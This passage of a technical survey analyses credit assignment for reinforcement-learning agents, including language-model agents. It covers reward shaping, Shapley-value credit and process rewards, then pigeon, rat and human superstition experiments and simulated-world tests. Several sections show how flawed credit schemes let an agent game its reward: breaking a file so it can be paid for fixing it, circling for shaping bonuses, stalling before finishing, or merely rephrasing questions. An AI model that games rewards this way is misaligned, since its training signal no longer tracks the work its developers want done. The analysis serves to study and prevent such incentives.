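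Without discounting, any division of the score among the words preserves the best policy, provided the total stays the same. Even giving the whole score to one randomly chosen word would preserve it. How well the division reflects each word's causal contribution affects how quickly the model learns, but not which policy is best. This argument fails with discounting, because the same reward is then worth more the earlier it arrives.

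The scheme must also keep the negative credits. In a successful run with a self-made obstacle, the Shapley values are 5/6 for the edit, 1/3 for the repair and −1/6 for the breakage, which add up to 1. If the scheme rewards positive credits but omits negative ones, the total rises to 7/6, and the agent gains by creating the obstacle whenever w is above 1/16.

### Potential differences

Potential differences also remove these incentives. Ten small steps that raise Φ from 0 to 1 earn the same total reward as one large step, apart from discounting, and breaking a file loses as much reward as repairing it earns. But potential differences cannot reproduce causal credit, because their total is the same for every run from a given starting point, whereas ablation credit in the backup example averages 0.18 for one policy and 0.9 for another.

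*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. It probes the agent's state at two points, scores each probe with the outcome reward, and rewards the agent with the difference between the two scores. *TACO* uses the shaping theorem to argue that this signal is sound, but does not claim a guarantee for the whole method. The training normalises the signal over groups of runs, and a probe only approximates the value of a state.

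The theorem's conditions are easy to break. Designers often stop a run after a fixed number of steps, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that the run may then end in a state whose potential is not zero. Suppose Φ is twice the share of subtasks completed and there is no discounting. An agent that completes 90 per cent of them and then waits for time to run out keeps a bonus of 1.8, while one that finishes the task ends at a potential of zero and earns only the outcome reward of 1.

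*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lets the potential depend on the whole history of a run, which suits a language model that reads all its earlier text. It requires the bonus to use the same discount factor as the return. If the return uses γ = 0.99 but the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), going from a potential of 0 to 1 and back earns a discounted total of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the bicycle agent can again gain reward by riding in circles.

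A potential can change during training without altering the best policy if the scheme uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as it did when the agent arrived. But Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that the best policy for the original task is preserved if the potential depends on the policy being trained. *Length Value Model* (2026) therefore recommends a potential that stays fixed during training. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers showed in 2022 that a 2015 method for converting any reward into potential form can alter the best policy.

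The method that Setlur and colleagues recommend takes the advantages from a separate policy, the prover, and so measures how much each step changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. Over a whole run these changes add up to the outcome minus the prover's initial chance, so using their sum as the reward would leave the best policy unchanged. But the update credits each step only with its own change, and leaves out the later changes that would cancel it, so the theorem does not apply.

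The prover can therefore cause the update to favour a worse step. Suppose one step gives the agent a success rate of 1 and lowers the prover's chance of success by 0.2, while another gives the agent 0.9 and raises the prover's chance by 0.1. With α = 1 the scores are 0.8 and 1, so the update favours the second step, even though the agent succeeds less often after it. To guard against this, Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover whose ratings of steps do not conflict too much with the agent's. Rewarding the prover's chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, is riskier still. They found that models trained this way with strong provers only rephrased the question.

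### Caps and step costs

Capping the credit a run can earn limits how far bonuses can lower the success rate. If the scheme that gives 0.1 per cause stops after three causes, the agent does best by splitting the job into three steps, which earns 0.970 × 1.3 = 1.26. Its success rate then falls only from 99 to 97 per cent. More generally, if the bonuses in a run always total between 0 and C, the policy that earns most has a success rate at most C below the best possible, because no change of policy can gain more than C in bonuses. The agent may still drop a backup that adds less than C to the success rate. With sources that work 99 per cent of the time, the backup adds 0.0099, and under a cap of 0.02 the agent can still earn more by dropping it.

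A penalty for each step discourages splitting one step into several. Going from one step to two raises the expected earnings from 1.089 to 1.176, so a penalty of 0.1 per step makes one step best. The same penalty also removes the incentive to use a helpful backup source. If each source works 90 per cent of the time, the second raises the success rate by 0.09. It also raises the expected bonus by at most 0.009 if only the source whose result the agent used earns a bonus. Together these gains are worth at most 0.099, slightly less than the penalty. Where steps use real money or time, the outcome reward should include a penalty, but its size should depend on how much they use rather than on the need to offset a bonus.

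### The policy-equivalence theorem

Li and colleagues replace the environment's rewards with their counterfactual Shapley values and state that this preserves the best policy. In every run the values add up to Y − Y¹, where Y¹ is the return of a replay in which the baseline policy chooses every action. Let J be a policy's expected return. The expected total credit is then:

J(policy in training) − J(baseline policy)

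With a fixed baseline, such as a random policy or an earlier version of the agent, the second term is a constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the two-query example with a random baseline, an agent that always queries the archive has an expected reward of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and one that never queries has an expected reward of −0.75. These rewards must be undiscounted, since Y already includes any discounting.

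In training, however, Li and colleagues use the current policy as its own baseline. The two terms are then equal, so the expected total is zero for every policy, whether the agent always succeeds or never sends a query. Maximising this total therefore cannot identify the best policy.

The proof leaves this out because it assumes that the baseline's expected return has no gradient, since the replay's actions are independent of the actual ones. The two sets of actions are independent, but they come from the same policy, so any change to the policy changes both expected returns equally. A later proof in the paper uses the fact that the expected total is zero at the optimal policy, but the same calculation gives zero at every other policy too.

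The gradient result still holds. For a single update, a designer can freeze the current policy as the baseline and consider only how the acting policy should change. Y¹ does not depend on the actual actions, so subtracting it does not change the update on average. Credit is again an estimate, which the designer can use to train an agent. But the expected total stays at zero as the agent improves, so the designer cannot use it to compare two agents or to see whether training is working.

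The form of the update can also affect the result. The lemma multiplies each step's direction by that step's own credit, whereas its proof multiplies every direction by the total credit. A calculation for this report shows the difference in the two-query example. Suppose the agent takes each step with probability 0.5 and has not sent B. The true gradient for making A more likely in that state is 0.125, which is also what the total credit gives. A's own credit, which is 0.375 if the agent sends A and −0.375 if it does not, gives only 0.094. The missing 0.031 comes from the credit for the earlier choice to skip B, which is −0.125 if the agent then sends A and −0.375 otherwise.

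Turning these credits into a fixed table of rewards can change which policies are best. Li and colleagues define the reward for an action in a state as its average credit under the current policy. If a designer computes these averages once, under the random policy, and trains a new agent on them, the agent receives 0.25 for sending B but only −0.25 + 0.375 = 0.125 for skipping B and sending A, although both routes always give a correct answer. Advantages from the same random policy would give 0.25 for both routes (−0.25 + 0.5 for the second), because in this example they are differences of a fixed potential, V.

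## Experiments on animals and people

The incentives calculated so far apply to learners that follow a known rule. Experiments are needed to find out whether real learners pick up ritual steps, which a learner keeps performing because reward followed them, even though they do nothing for the result. Psychologists have tested this on animals since the 1940s. In the simplest design, a timer delivers the reward, so nothing the animal does can affect it.

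### Skinner's pigeons

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), used this design with eight hungry pigeons. For a few minutes each day, a clock swung a food hopper into the cage every 15 seconds and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor. None of these movements had been noticeable before the regular feedings began.

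Skinner explained these behaviors by feedback. Food strengthens whatever the bird is doing when the food arrives, so the bird is more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding. (Under a plain policy gradient, a chance run of notes can make a useless note habitual in much the same way.) The bird then behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movement and the food. Skinner compared this to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

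Skinner fed one bird once a minute, regardless of what it did, and it began hopping from its right foot to its left. After he ended the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he gave it free food again. After he extinguished the hopping a second time and resumed the timed feeding, the bird began walking about the cage instead, as one would expect if chance determines which ritual a bird develops.

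The paper does not report what each bird was doing each time food arrived, so it does not show that accidental pairings with food selected the movements. Its only quantitative data are a record of one bird's steps, as Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response-independent schedules*.

### Feeding responses

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with closer observation. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds, and an observer recorded what each bird did in each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as circling or flapping their wings. Later in the interval, each bird settled into one response and continued it until food came. In all four birds, this final response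 eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

Accidental reward does not explain the pecking well. In the first sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. On Skinner's account, this behavior should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird, which had never pecked before, switched between its seventh and eighth sessions.

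Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that food makes pigeons peck, and that when food comes at a regular time, that time begins to trigger pecking before the food arrives, roughly as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. They conceded that this did not cover every case. It fits a 1969 experiment they describe, in which Williams and Williams lit a key shortly before food. Pigeons kept pecking the key even though a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food. No theory of credit, right or wrong, would explain why the pigeons kept taking a step that prevented the reward.

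Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, tested accidental reward more directly, mostly with four birds per experiment and food every 15 seconds. In their first experiment all the birds did nearly the same things. They circled away after eating, then returned to the hopper wall, where they stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. Several further experiments tried to change this pattern:

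- Two birds first learned to peck for food and two to turn in circles, which gave those actions a head start in any accidental pairing. Once food was free, both actions declined rapidly and the usual wall behaviour replaced them.
- Birds that had stopped responding after 12 sessions without food went back to the usual wall behaviour when free food resumed, unlike Skinner's hopping bird.
- Paying birds for staying near the hopper, with the rate of feeding held constant, did not consistently increase the time they spent there.
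- When being near the hopper cancelled the next feeding, all four birds still developed the wall behaviour at first. One kept it up. In the other three it declined, and they mostly stood to one side or circled, as birds on free food also do.

Timberlake and Lucas rarely saw pecking, so their results count against both Skinner's explanation and the specific one that Staddon and Simmelhag favoured. They concluded that regular food triggers parts of the pigeon's natural search for food. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, later work found that chickens on free food scratch and peck at the floor, which is how their wild relatives forage.

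These experiments do not completely rule out accidental reward. The penalty for standing near the hopper changed most birds' behaviour, and Timberlake and Lucas accept that they cannot disprove with certainty that accidental pairings help to maintain behaviour that food first triggered. Skinner was not persuaded, and insisted in *Upon Further Reflection* that free food soon produces "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography". Timberlake and Lucas suspect that he watched mainly the early sessions and noted single movements without a fixed list of categories, which would have made the birds look more different than they were.

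Another test uses pigeons that already peck a key for food. Experimenters start delivering the food whether or not the pigeons peck, but about as often as before. Many pecks will still come just before food, so if accidental pairing is enough to reinforce pecking, the pigeons should keep pecking. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that in many such studies pecking fell, often to near zero.

### Rituals in people

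In *Superstitious Behavior in Humans*, Ono (1987) put twenty students, one at a time, in a booth with three levers and a counter, and did not ask them to do anything in particular. Points arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, either exactly or on average, regardless of what the students did. Three students developed persistent superstitious behaviour. One gave a few short pulls on a lever followed by long ones, another touched many things in the booth, and the third responded in a biased way to coloured signals that had no consistent relation to the points. Most of the others showed no consistent pattern.

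Coincidental reward can produce a lasting ritual in a person, but it usually did not in Ono's experiment. The design also does not show how the rituals formed. Ingvarsson and Fernandez observe that people in such studies can make up a rule about what earns the points and then follow it, which is different from having an action strengthened by a reward that happened to come after it.

A useless step persists more when it accompanies one that works. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Presses on one earned a reward at intervals averaging 30 seconds, while presses on the other never did. Most people pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless button when Catania and Cutts added a delay after each switch between buttons, so that a press on the useless one could no longer come just before a reward. The people who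 pressed both buttons resemble the agent that writes a note and then sends a query that works. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that the useless presses may never have depended on reward.

### When free rewards make an action pointless

A timer removes any effect of the action from the start. Contingency degradation begins with an action that does produce reward, then adds free rewards until the action makes no difference. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) gives the standard measure:

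ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

Suppose a rat gets water with probability 0.05 in each second that it presses a lever, and never otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.05. If water also comes with probability 0.05 in each second without a press, ΔP falls to 0, even though water follows a press as often as before.

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, set the probabilities second by second in this way for 57 rats. Hammond first trained them all to press under a high positive contingency, then moved them to a lower, zero or negative one. The rats pressed less as the contingency fell. At zero contingency, a press was still as likely to bring water as it had been during training, so neither extinction nor a loss of pairings explains the decline.

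The rats' behaviour therefore followed something close to the advantage. If a rat presses with probability π, and only the current second matters, the advantage of a press is (1 − π) × ΔP, which is zero when ΔP is zero. A zero advantage gives the rat no reason either to press or to stop, so something else must have lowered the rate. Possible causes include the effort of pressing and reduced thirst, because free water makes any further water less valuable.

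Later designs control for the effect of being full. In one session of *Controlling one's world* (2021), a primate study, the free juice was the same as the juice the animal was working for, and in another it was different. Being full should reduce responding in both sessions, whereas the action being pointless should reduce it only in the first. Some studies, such as *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* (2023), train rats to perform two actions for different foods, then weaken the link between one action and its food while both actions still earn food.

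In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026), mice pressed a lever less after eight days in which food came at random, about every 80 seconds. But their presses had also stopped producing food, so the experiment doesn't isolate causal influence. The mice might simply have been responding to fewer pairings of presses and food.

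Evidence from people is mixed. The 2025 study tested whether, after long training, people would keep performing an action out of habit once it began to reduce the chance of reward. It did not detect such habits, but this may be because none formed or because the test is insensitive. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019) asked people after each two-minute block how far pressing a key caused the reward. In people with the disorder, key pressing did not match this knowledge. A learner can thus judge causes correctly without acting on that judgement, and a measure of behaviour alone would miss this.

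### Tracing a single reward

Rates of pressing are averages over many seconds. They can show that an animal is sensitive to how much an action helps in general, but not whether it can tell which particular rewards its action produced. In 1978, Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if they had caused a particular event. A lit key went dark, sometimes because the pigeon had pecked it and sometimes by itself. The pigeon then earned food by choosing the side key that matched the cause. The birds were right in 80 to 90 per cent of trials.

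In *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (2023), Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the experiment with six pigeons and varied the event. The birds again did well when the event was a light going out. They did worse when it was a three-second blackout and were close to chance when it was food, even after extra training. This looks like a serious limitation, because credit assignment has to trace rewards to their causes.

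It may not be a failure of causal judgement, though. A bird has to turn away from the keys to eat, and eating might disrupt its memory of the peck or its readiness to choose. The birds also showed no general bias towards reporting that they had caused the food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues expected such a bias if superstition came from wrongly attributing rewards to one's own actions.

### How people judge redundant causes

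None of these experiments includes a backup that would have produced the same reward. Researchers study how people judge cases that do by describing or showing an event and asking for ratings.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, studied responsibility in groups whose members jointly produce a result. Their model combines pivotality, which is whether a member made a difference to the result, with criticality, which is how important the member seemed before anyone acted. Pivotality builds on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A member should seem more critical if everyone has to succeed than if one success is enough. The model accounted for results from earlier studies, and a new experiment that varied both quantities also supported it.

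Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, ran three experiments on group tasks in which some members could substitute for each other and others could not. Blame depended on the number of ways a member could have become pivotal, and not only on the shortest way. Suppose a team needs C to succeed and also needs either A or B, and all three fail. A would have become pivotal if C had succeeded, and C would have become pivotal if A or B had succeeded. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A and C a responsibility of 1/2 each because one change is enough to make either of them pivotal, even though C has two such routes and A has one.

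People also hold members responsible when their contributions made no relevant difference. In *Attributing Responsibility*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) call this a major limitation of models that tie responsibility closely to difference-making. However, participants in these studies rate responsibility, and their ratings of a person may include views about effort or duty that have nothing to do with causation.

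### Preemption among colliding balls

Physical events avoid that complication. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues explain in *Eye-tracking causality* that theories of causal judgement make different predictions about such events. On a process theory, people consider only what happened and the mechanism linking cause to effect, while on a counterfactual theory they apply something like the but-for test.

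Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, compared pairs of situations in which the same thing happened but something different would have happened without the candidate cause. For instance, one ball might knock another through a gate. Without the collision, the second ball would have gone through anyway in one situation and missed in the other. People's causal judgements differed greatly within such pairs. The paper's model, which assumes that people mentally simulate the event without the candidate cause, fitted these judgements better than a rival model that used only features of what happened.

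With one candidate cause, this simulation is a but-for test, which fails when a backup cause would have produced the same result. A poster by Gerstenberg and colleagues, *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments*, therefore compares versions of the model that add other tests. One test is whether a ball affected how the result came about, even if the result would have happened anyway.

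| Ball | Affected whether the result occurred | Affected how it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two redundant balls | No | Yes |
| Preempting ball | No | Yes |
| Preempted ball | No | No |

A passes the "how" test and B fails it, as the story of the two queries suggests they should. A third test, for sufficiency, gives the same labels in these cases. The "how" test resembles describing the result in more detail, a fix that Lewis rejected because it counts too many things as causes.

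The good fit shows that people's ratings vary with simulated alternatives, but not that the ratings are correct. Colliding balls are also easier to simulate than most events. Gerstenberg's review *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* reports that the model also predicts judgements about omissions and people who help or hinder one another.

People's ratings of cause can conflict with their but-for judgements. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (2026), participants judged two people, A and B, who both contributed to a victim's death. They put the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 14.8 per cent without A and 22.6 per cent without B, so they considered A more necessary. Yet they tended to rate B as more of a cause and more to blame. A training scheme that assigned credit using ratings like these would give more credit to the step that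 people judged less necessary.

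## Experiments in small simulated worlds

In a small simulated world, the experimenter writes the rules and can calculate what each action contributes. This provides an independent check on which step deserved the credit, which people's ratings do not. Some researchers use such worlds to test whether better credit assignment makes an agent learn faster. Others apply definitions of actual causation to the runs of simulated agents.

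### Keys, apples and treasure

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA in a corridor where an agent can pick up a key in its first step. The agent then passes apples that give rewards of varying size. At the end it reaches a door, where it gets a treasure if it has the key. The apples make the agent's total reward vary from run to run, which hides the effect of picking up the key.

With 100 steps between key and door, they compared COCOA with REINFORCE, several other ways of estimating the gradient, and both versions of hindsight credit assignment, the 2019 method that COCOA builds on. In one comparison they calculated all the probabilities exactly, so that badly trained networks could not affect the results. COCOA almost immediately learned to take the key, while both hindsight versions did barely better than REINFORCE. COCOA also learned fastest when networks had to estimate the probabilities.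 As the corridor grew longer, COCOA kept collecting the treasure while the other methods got worse.

The state-based hindsight method fails because the state records whether the agent has the key. Picking up the key contributes to reaching every later state in which the agent holds it, including those where it collects apples. The method therefore credits picking up the key for the apples, and this spurious credit obscures the credit for the treasure. COCOA avoids this problem by conditioning on the reward. The return-based hindsight method fails because it is biased.

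COCOA's remedy depends on telling rewards apart. When Meulemans and colleagues gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that identifies rewards by their size did noticeably worse, but a version that learned features of the rewarding object still did well. The description of the outcome affects which steps get credit for it, as with the choice between recording "correct" and "correct, from the index".

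In a second task, the agent made several decisions whose rewards came later, mixed in with other decisions and rewards. The task simplifies one that Mesnard and colleagues used in 2021 for counterfactual credit assignment, a method that uses later events the action did not influence to predict the return, then subtracts that prediction from the actual return. COCOA again outperformed the methods it was compared with, and it learned that a decision in one context contributes nothing to rewards in another.

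### Skill or luck

Li and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They combined their counterfactual Shapley values with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, and compared the result with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight earlier credit methods, including COCOA and hindsight credit assignment. They counted a training run as a success if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action with a probability above 0.9 wherever the choice mattered.

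The main task is a 100-step version of the two-branch environment. The first action leads either to a reward that depends on the last action (the skill branch) or to one decided by a coin toss (the luck branch), and the actions in between have no effect. An agent that plays the last action correctly gets about twice as much reward on average from the skill branch as from the luck branch.

With 50 random seeds per condition and no added noise, several older methods matched or beat the new one. Li and colleagues attribute its slight shortfall to using only one replay per run, which makes the credits imprecise. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. If each of the 100 steps carries such noise, a run's return has a standard deviation of about 29, while the two branches differ in value by less than 0.5. With the noise added, the new method succeeded more often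 than all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

Their explanation is that the recorded run and its replay share the same noise, so subtracting one return from the other cancels it. In a one-step example in the paper's appendix, a coin toss adds 0 or 100 to the reward, and the action adds 0 or 1. The coin's contribution has a variance of 2,500, but if both runs use the same toss, their rewards differ by exactly 1.

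This explanation fits the later actions better than the first action. Replacing a useless action in the middle of a run doesn't change the next state, so the replay rejoins the recorded run and reuses its noise. Replacing the first action can send the run to the other branch, where no state matches the record. The simulator then draws new noise for every remaining step, and this noise doesn't cancel against the noise in the recorded run.

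Li and colleagues also report that only their method, of those tested, gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. This result depends on how the coin is treated. A simplified version has only the two decisions that matter, a random policy, and a coin that lands as soon as the run enters the luck branch. In a run that wins the coin toss, redrawing the first action leaves the run unchanged half the time. Otherwise the run goes to the skill branch, where a random last action succeeds half the time. The average return falls from 1 to 0.75, so the first action gets a credit of 0.25.

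In a run that succeeds by skill, redrawing the first action alone also lowers the expected reward by 0.25. Redrawing it after the last action has been redrawn lowers the expected reward no further, so the Shapley average is 0.125. The method therefore gives the first action twice as much credit in a lucky success as in a skilled one. When a run loses the coin toss, the first action gets −0.25, so choosing the luck branch earns 0 credit on average. The method separates skill from luck over many runs, which is enough for training, but someone who inspected a single successful run could be misled.

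The appendix reports a larger experiment, with 1,000 training runs per condition, in which only the first few actions affected the final reward. With 100 steps, noise of 10 and a single action that affected the reward, the new method always succeeded. REINFORCE succeeded about 58 per cent of the time and PPO about 5 per cent.

### The combination lock

In the combination lock, the agent must choose the correct action at each of T positions to earn a reward of 1. At each position it can also take a shortcut, which ends the run with an immediate reward. After discounting, a shortcut is always worth slightly less than half as much as opening the lock.

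An agent that chose at random would open a 25-step lock about once in 33 million attempts. Li and colleagues therefore started every method with one successful run, so the experiment tests whether a method can learn from a known success, not whether it can find one. They tried locks of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps, with 20 seeds each. The older methods' performance collapsed by 15 steps. Only the new method still worked on longer locks, and its performance declined at the longest lengths because almost all replays with random replacements fail to open the lock.

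The successful version combined the credits with prioritised replay, which returns more often to stretches of past runs where the credits were large. Without this replay, the counterfactual Shapley values failed to scale, because failed runs crowded out the one success. PPO with prioritised replay also failed.

### The same run with two baseline policies

DoorKey is a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Li and colleagues took one optimal run of 13 steps and calculated each step's credit against two baseline policies, without training an agent on the grid.

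Measured against a baseline policy that acts at random, all steps got nearly equal credit, but the credit declined after the door opened because a random agent is increasingly likely to reach the goal by accident from there. The second baseline policy takes the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls, and it never picks up the key or opens the door. Measured against this policy, the steps after the door got almost no credit, and the total was divided equally among picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the policy would not have made.

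Picking up the key earned no reward itself but got about as much credit as opening the door five steps later, which is a good result for a method meant to handle delayed rewards. Li and colleagues present the near-zero credits as an instance of causal admissibility, the requirement that non-causes get zero credit. But the steps after the door did take the agent to the goal, and they get almost no credit only because the baseline policy would have taken them too. A step's credit therefore depends on the baseline policy, even though whether the step caused the success does not.

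### The price of a replay, and the missing cases

Each replay takes about as many simulated steps as the original run. In the skill-or-luck task, one replay per run doubled the steps per episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes, so it still used fewer steps overall. In the lock, it used 16 replays per run and needed fewer episodes than the other methods, but not fewer simulated steps in total.

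The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. None of the ten methods they compare it with uses this ability. A simple baseline could use it by restarting from each recorded state several times and averaging the returns to estimate the advantage. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the Shapley values and how much from the ability to restart.

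None of the tasks contains the case that divides the definitions of causation, a success with a redundant or preempted step:

| Task | What a success depends on | Redundant or preempted steps in a success |
|---|---|---|
| Key and treasure | Picking up the key | None |
| Skill or luck | The branch, then the last action or the coin | None |
| Combination lock | Every action | None |
| DoorKey, optimal run | Every action | None |
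| First few actions matter | All of those actions | None |

Two of the tasks come close. In the skill-or-luck task, the first action is a switch whenever the coin would also have given the reward, because the choice of branch then affects only how the reward comes about. In the last task, one wrong early action is enough for failure, so two wrong ones are redundant causes of it. Li and colleagues do not examine the credits in either situation. The tasks also offer no backup that an agent could keep or drop, so they cannot test whether using credit as reward would teach it to drop one.

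### Responsibility in a team

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic apply definitions of causation directly to agents' actions, including in cases where one action is a backup for another. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and always poisons it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

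Their version of the but-for test allows a cause to consist of several actions. Cancelling only the first poisoning would not save the victim, because the assassin would then use his second chance. Under this test, the cause of death is therefore the combination of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition does better because it holds the second action at its actual value, so the first poisoning alone counts as the cause.

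In another example, the modified definition gives the odd verdict. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Had the bodyguard put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. But with the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death.

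Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. It starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. An action in the set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined run where those actions are changed. Otherwise, the action is only part of the surrounding contingency. This definition gives the expected answer in both examples. The first poisoning is the cause in one. In the other, poisoning the wine is a cause, but placing the antidote is not.

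The definition gives the wrong result for the two queries. Suppose that the agent sent B and then A, and that it would have sent A in any case. Changing either query alone leaves the answer correct, so the smallest set of actions that must change to make it wrong contains both. In the imagined run, the agent has the same information when it decides whether to send B, but when it gets to A it knows that it did not send B. The definition therefore makes B the cause and A part of the contingency, although A supplied the answer. This happens because only actions can appear in a cause or a contingency, so the definition cannot refer to which query's result the agent used. The same restriction makes the paper's version of the Halpern-Pearl definition treat A and B as redundant.

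Triantafyllou and colleagues used a card game for two teams of two players. In each round the players bid cards for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. All players followed fixed rules, without learning. For each deck size from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the team under study failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure. Even a five-round game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness.

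They then counted how often the older definitions broke two rules. The first requires agents to have the same information about any action in a cause, and the second requires the cause and contingency together to be as small as possible. The team took 12 actions in each six-round game. In half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition broke the first rule for at least two actions, and the but-for test broke it for at least three. Correcting the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula. The new definition satisfies both rules by construction, so these counts measure how often the older definitions disagree with it more than how often they are wrong.

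Under the formula that counts variables held fixed, the assassin with a backup plan has a responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have poisoned the water only once has a responsibility of 1. An agent can therefore reduce its responsibility by planning to do the same harm again. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting the agent's own actions in the contingency. The same change would help in assigning credit for successes, since otherwise an agent loses credit for a useful step by having a backup ready.

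### Avoiding being the cause of harm

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, Herlau (2022) built causation into the reward itself. An agent camps in a dry forest. It earns 10 for a safe campfire and 20 for an unsafe one, which takes less effort but burns down the forest. The agent loses 100 if the forest burns down, and an arsonist will eventually burn it down whatever the agent does. The total is therefore −90 for safe camping and −80 for unsafe camping, so an ordinary learner chooses the unsafe fire.

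The method starts from one of the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions, which allows variables to be set to values they never had. If both fires happen, the unsafe campfire is a cause because the outcome would have depended on it if the arsonist had stayed away. Herlau adds a blame factor between 0 and 1, which is the fraction by which the agent's action shortens the expected time until the cause occurs, compared with the action that would delay it longest. The agent's penalty is 100 times the highest blame factor among the causes of the fire.

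When actions always took effect, the 50 trained agents gave the unsafe campfire a blame factor of 0.989 and the arsonist's act 0.002. With these factors, safe camping is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 and unsafe camping is worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, so the agent camps safely. Its average return under the original rewards was −90.008, compared with −80.000 for the ordinary learner. When actions sometimes failed, the blame factors were 0.741 for the unsafe campfire and 0.016 for the arsonist's act, and the agent still learned to camp safely.

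The simulation mostly avoids the problem of overdetermined harm that its story describes. A run ends when the forest burns, so if the agent burns it first, the arsonist never acts and the causal model contains no arson. In that model the forest would have survived without the campfire, so the campfire counts as the cause even under the but-for test. The Halpern-Pearl definition would be needed only if both fires started before the run ended. Herlau considers the differences between definitions minute in practice, but with two fires, only the pair would count as a cause under the 2015 definition, and the blame factor would have to be calculated for the pair.

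The experiment shows that a causal penalty can change what an agent learns. The penalty can do this here because Herlau wrote the causal graph by hand and specified how each state of the simulation sets the graph's variables.

### Which objects mattered

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, tried to learn causes from data instead. They begin with a problem that is hidden when variables are yes-or-no. A robot at position 49 pushes a block from position 50 to 52, while an obstacle sits behind the robot at position 20. The block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had been directly in front of it, so the obstacle's position counts as a cause of the successful push. So does the position of every other object that could have been in the way.

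The same problem is worse for language-model agents. In the two-query example, the only alternative to writing the note was not writing it. A real agent could have issued any command at that point, including one that deleted the index's reply. If any alternative counts, writing the note is a but-for cause of the correct answer, because deleting the reply instead would have prevented that answer.

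As a remedy, Chuck and colleagues propose the functional actual cause, which adds a condition to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The new definition divides all possible states into regions according to which variables the outcome depends on in each region. The obstacle counts as a cause only in the region where it is close enough to affect the push. Among the possible divisions, the definition selects the one that needs the fewest variables over all states. This rule serves as an account of normality, so nobody has to write one by hand.

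The method trains two neural networks together. One selects the variables that matter in a given state, and the other predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training penalises wrong predictions and selecting more variables. The experiments compare the method with three others: one that measures how sensitive a prediction is to each input, one that uses attention weights, and one that varies each input at random. The error is the percentage of wrong judgements about whether a variable was a cause.

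| World | New method | Sensitivity | Attention | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, one input | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Random vectors, three inputs | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Random vectors, 20 dimensions | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| Random vectors, input rarely matters | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
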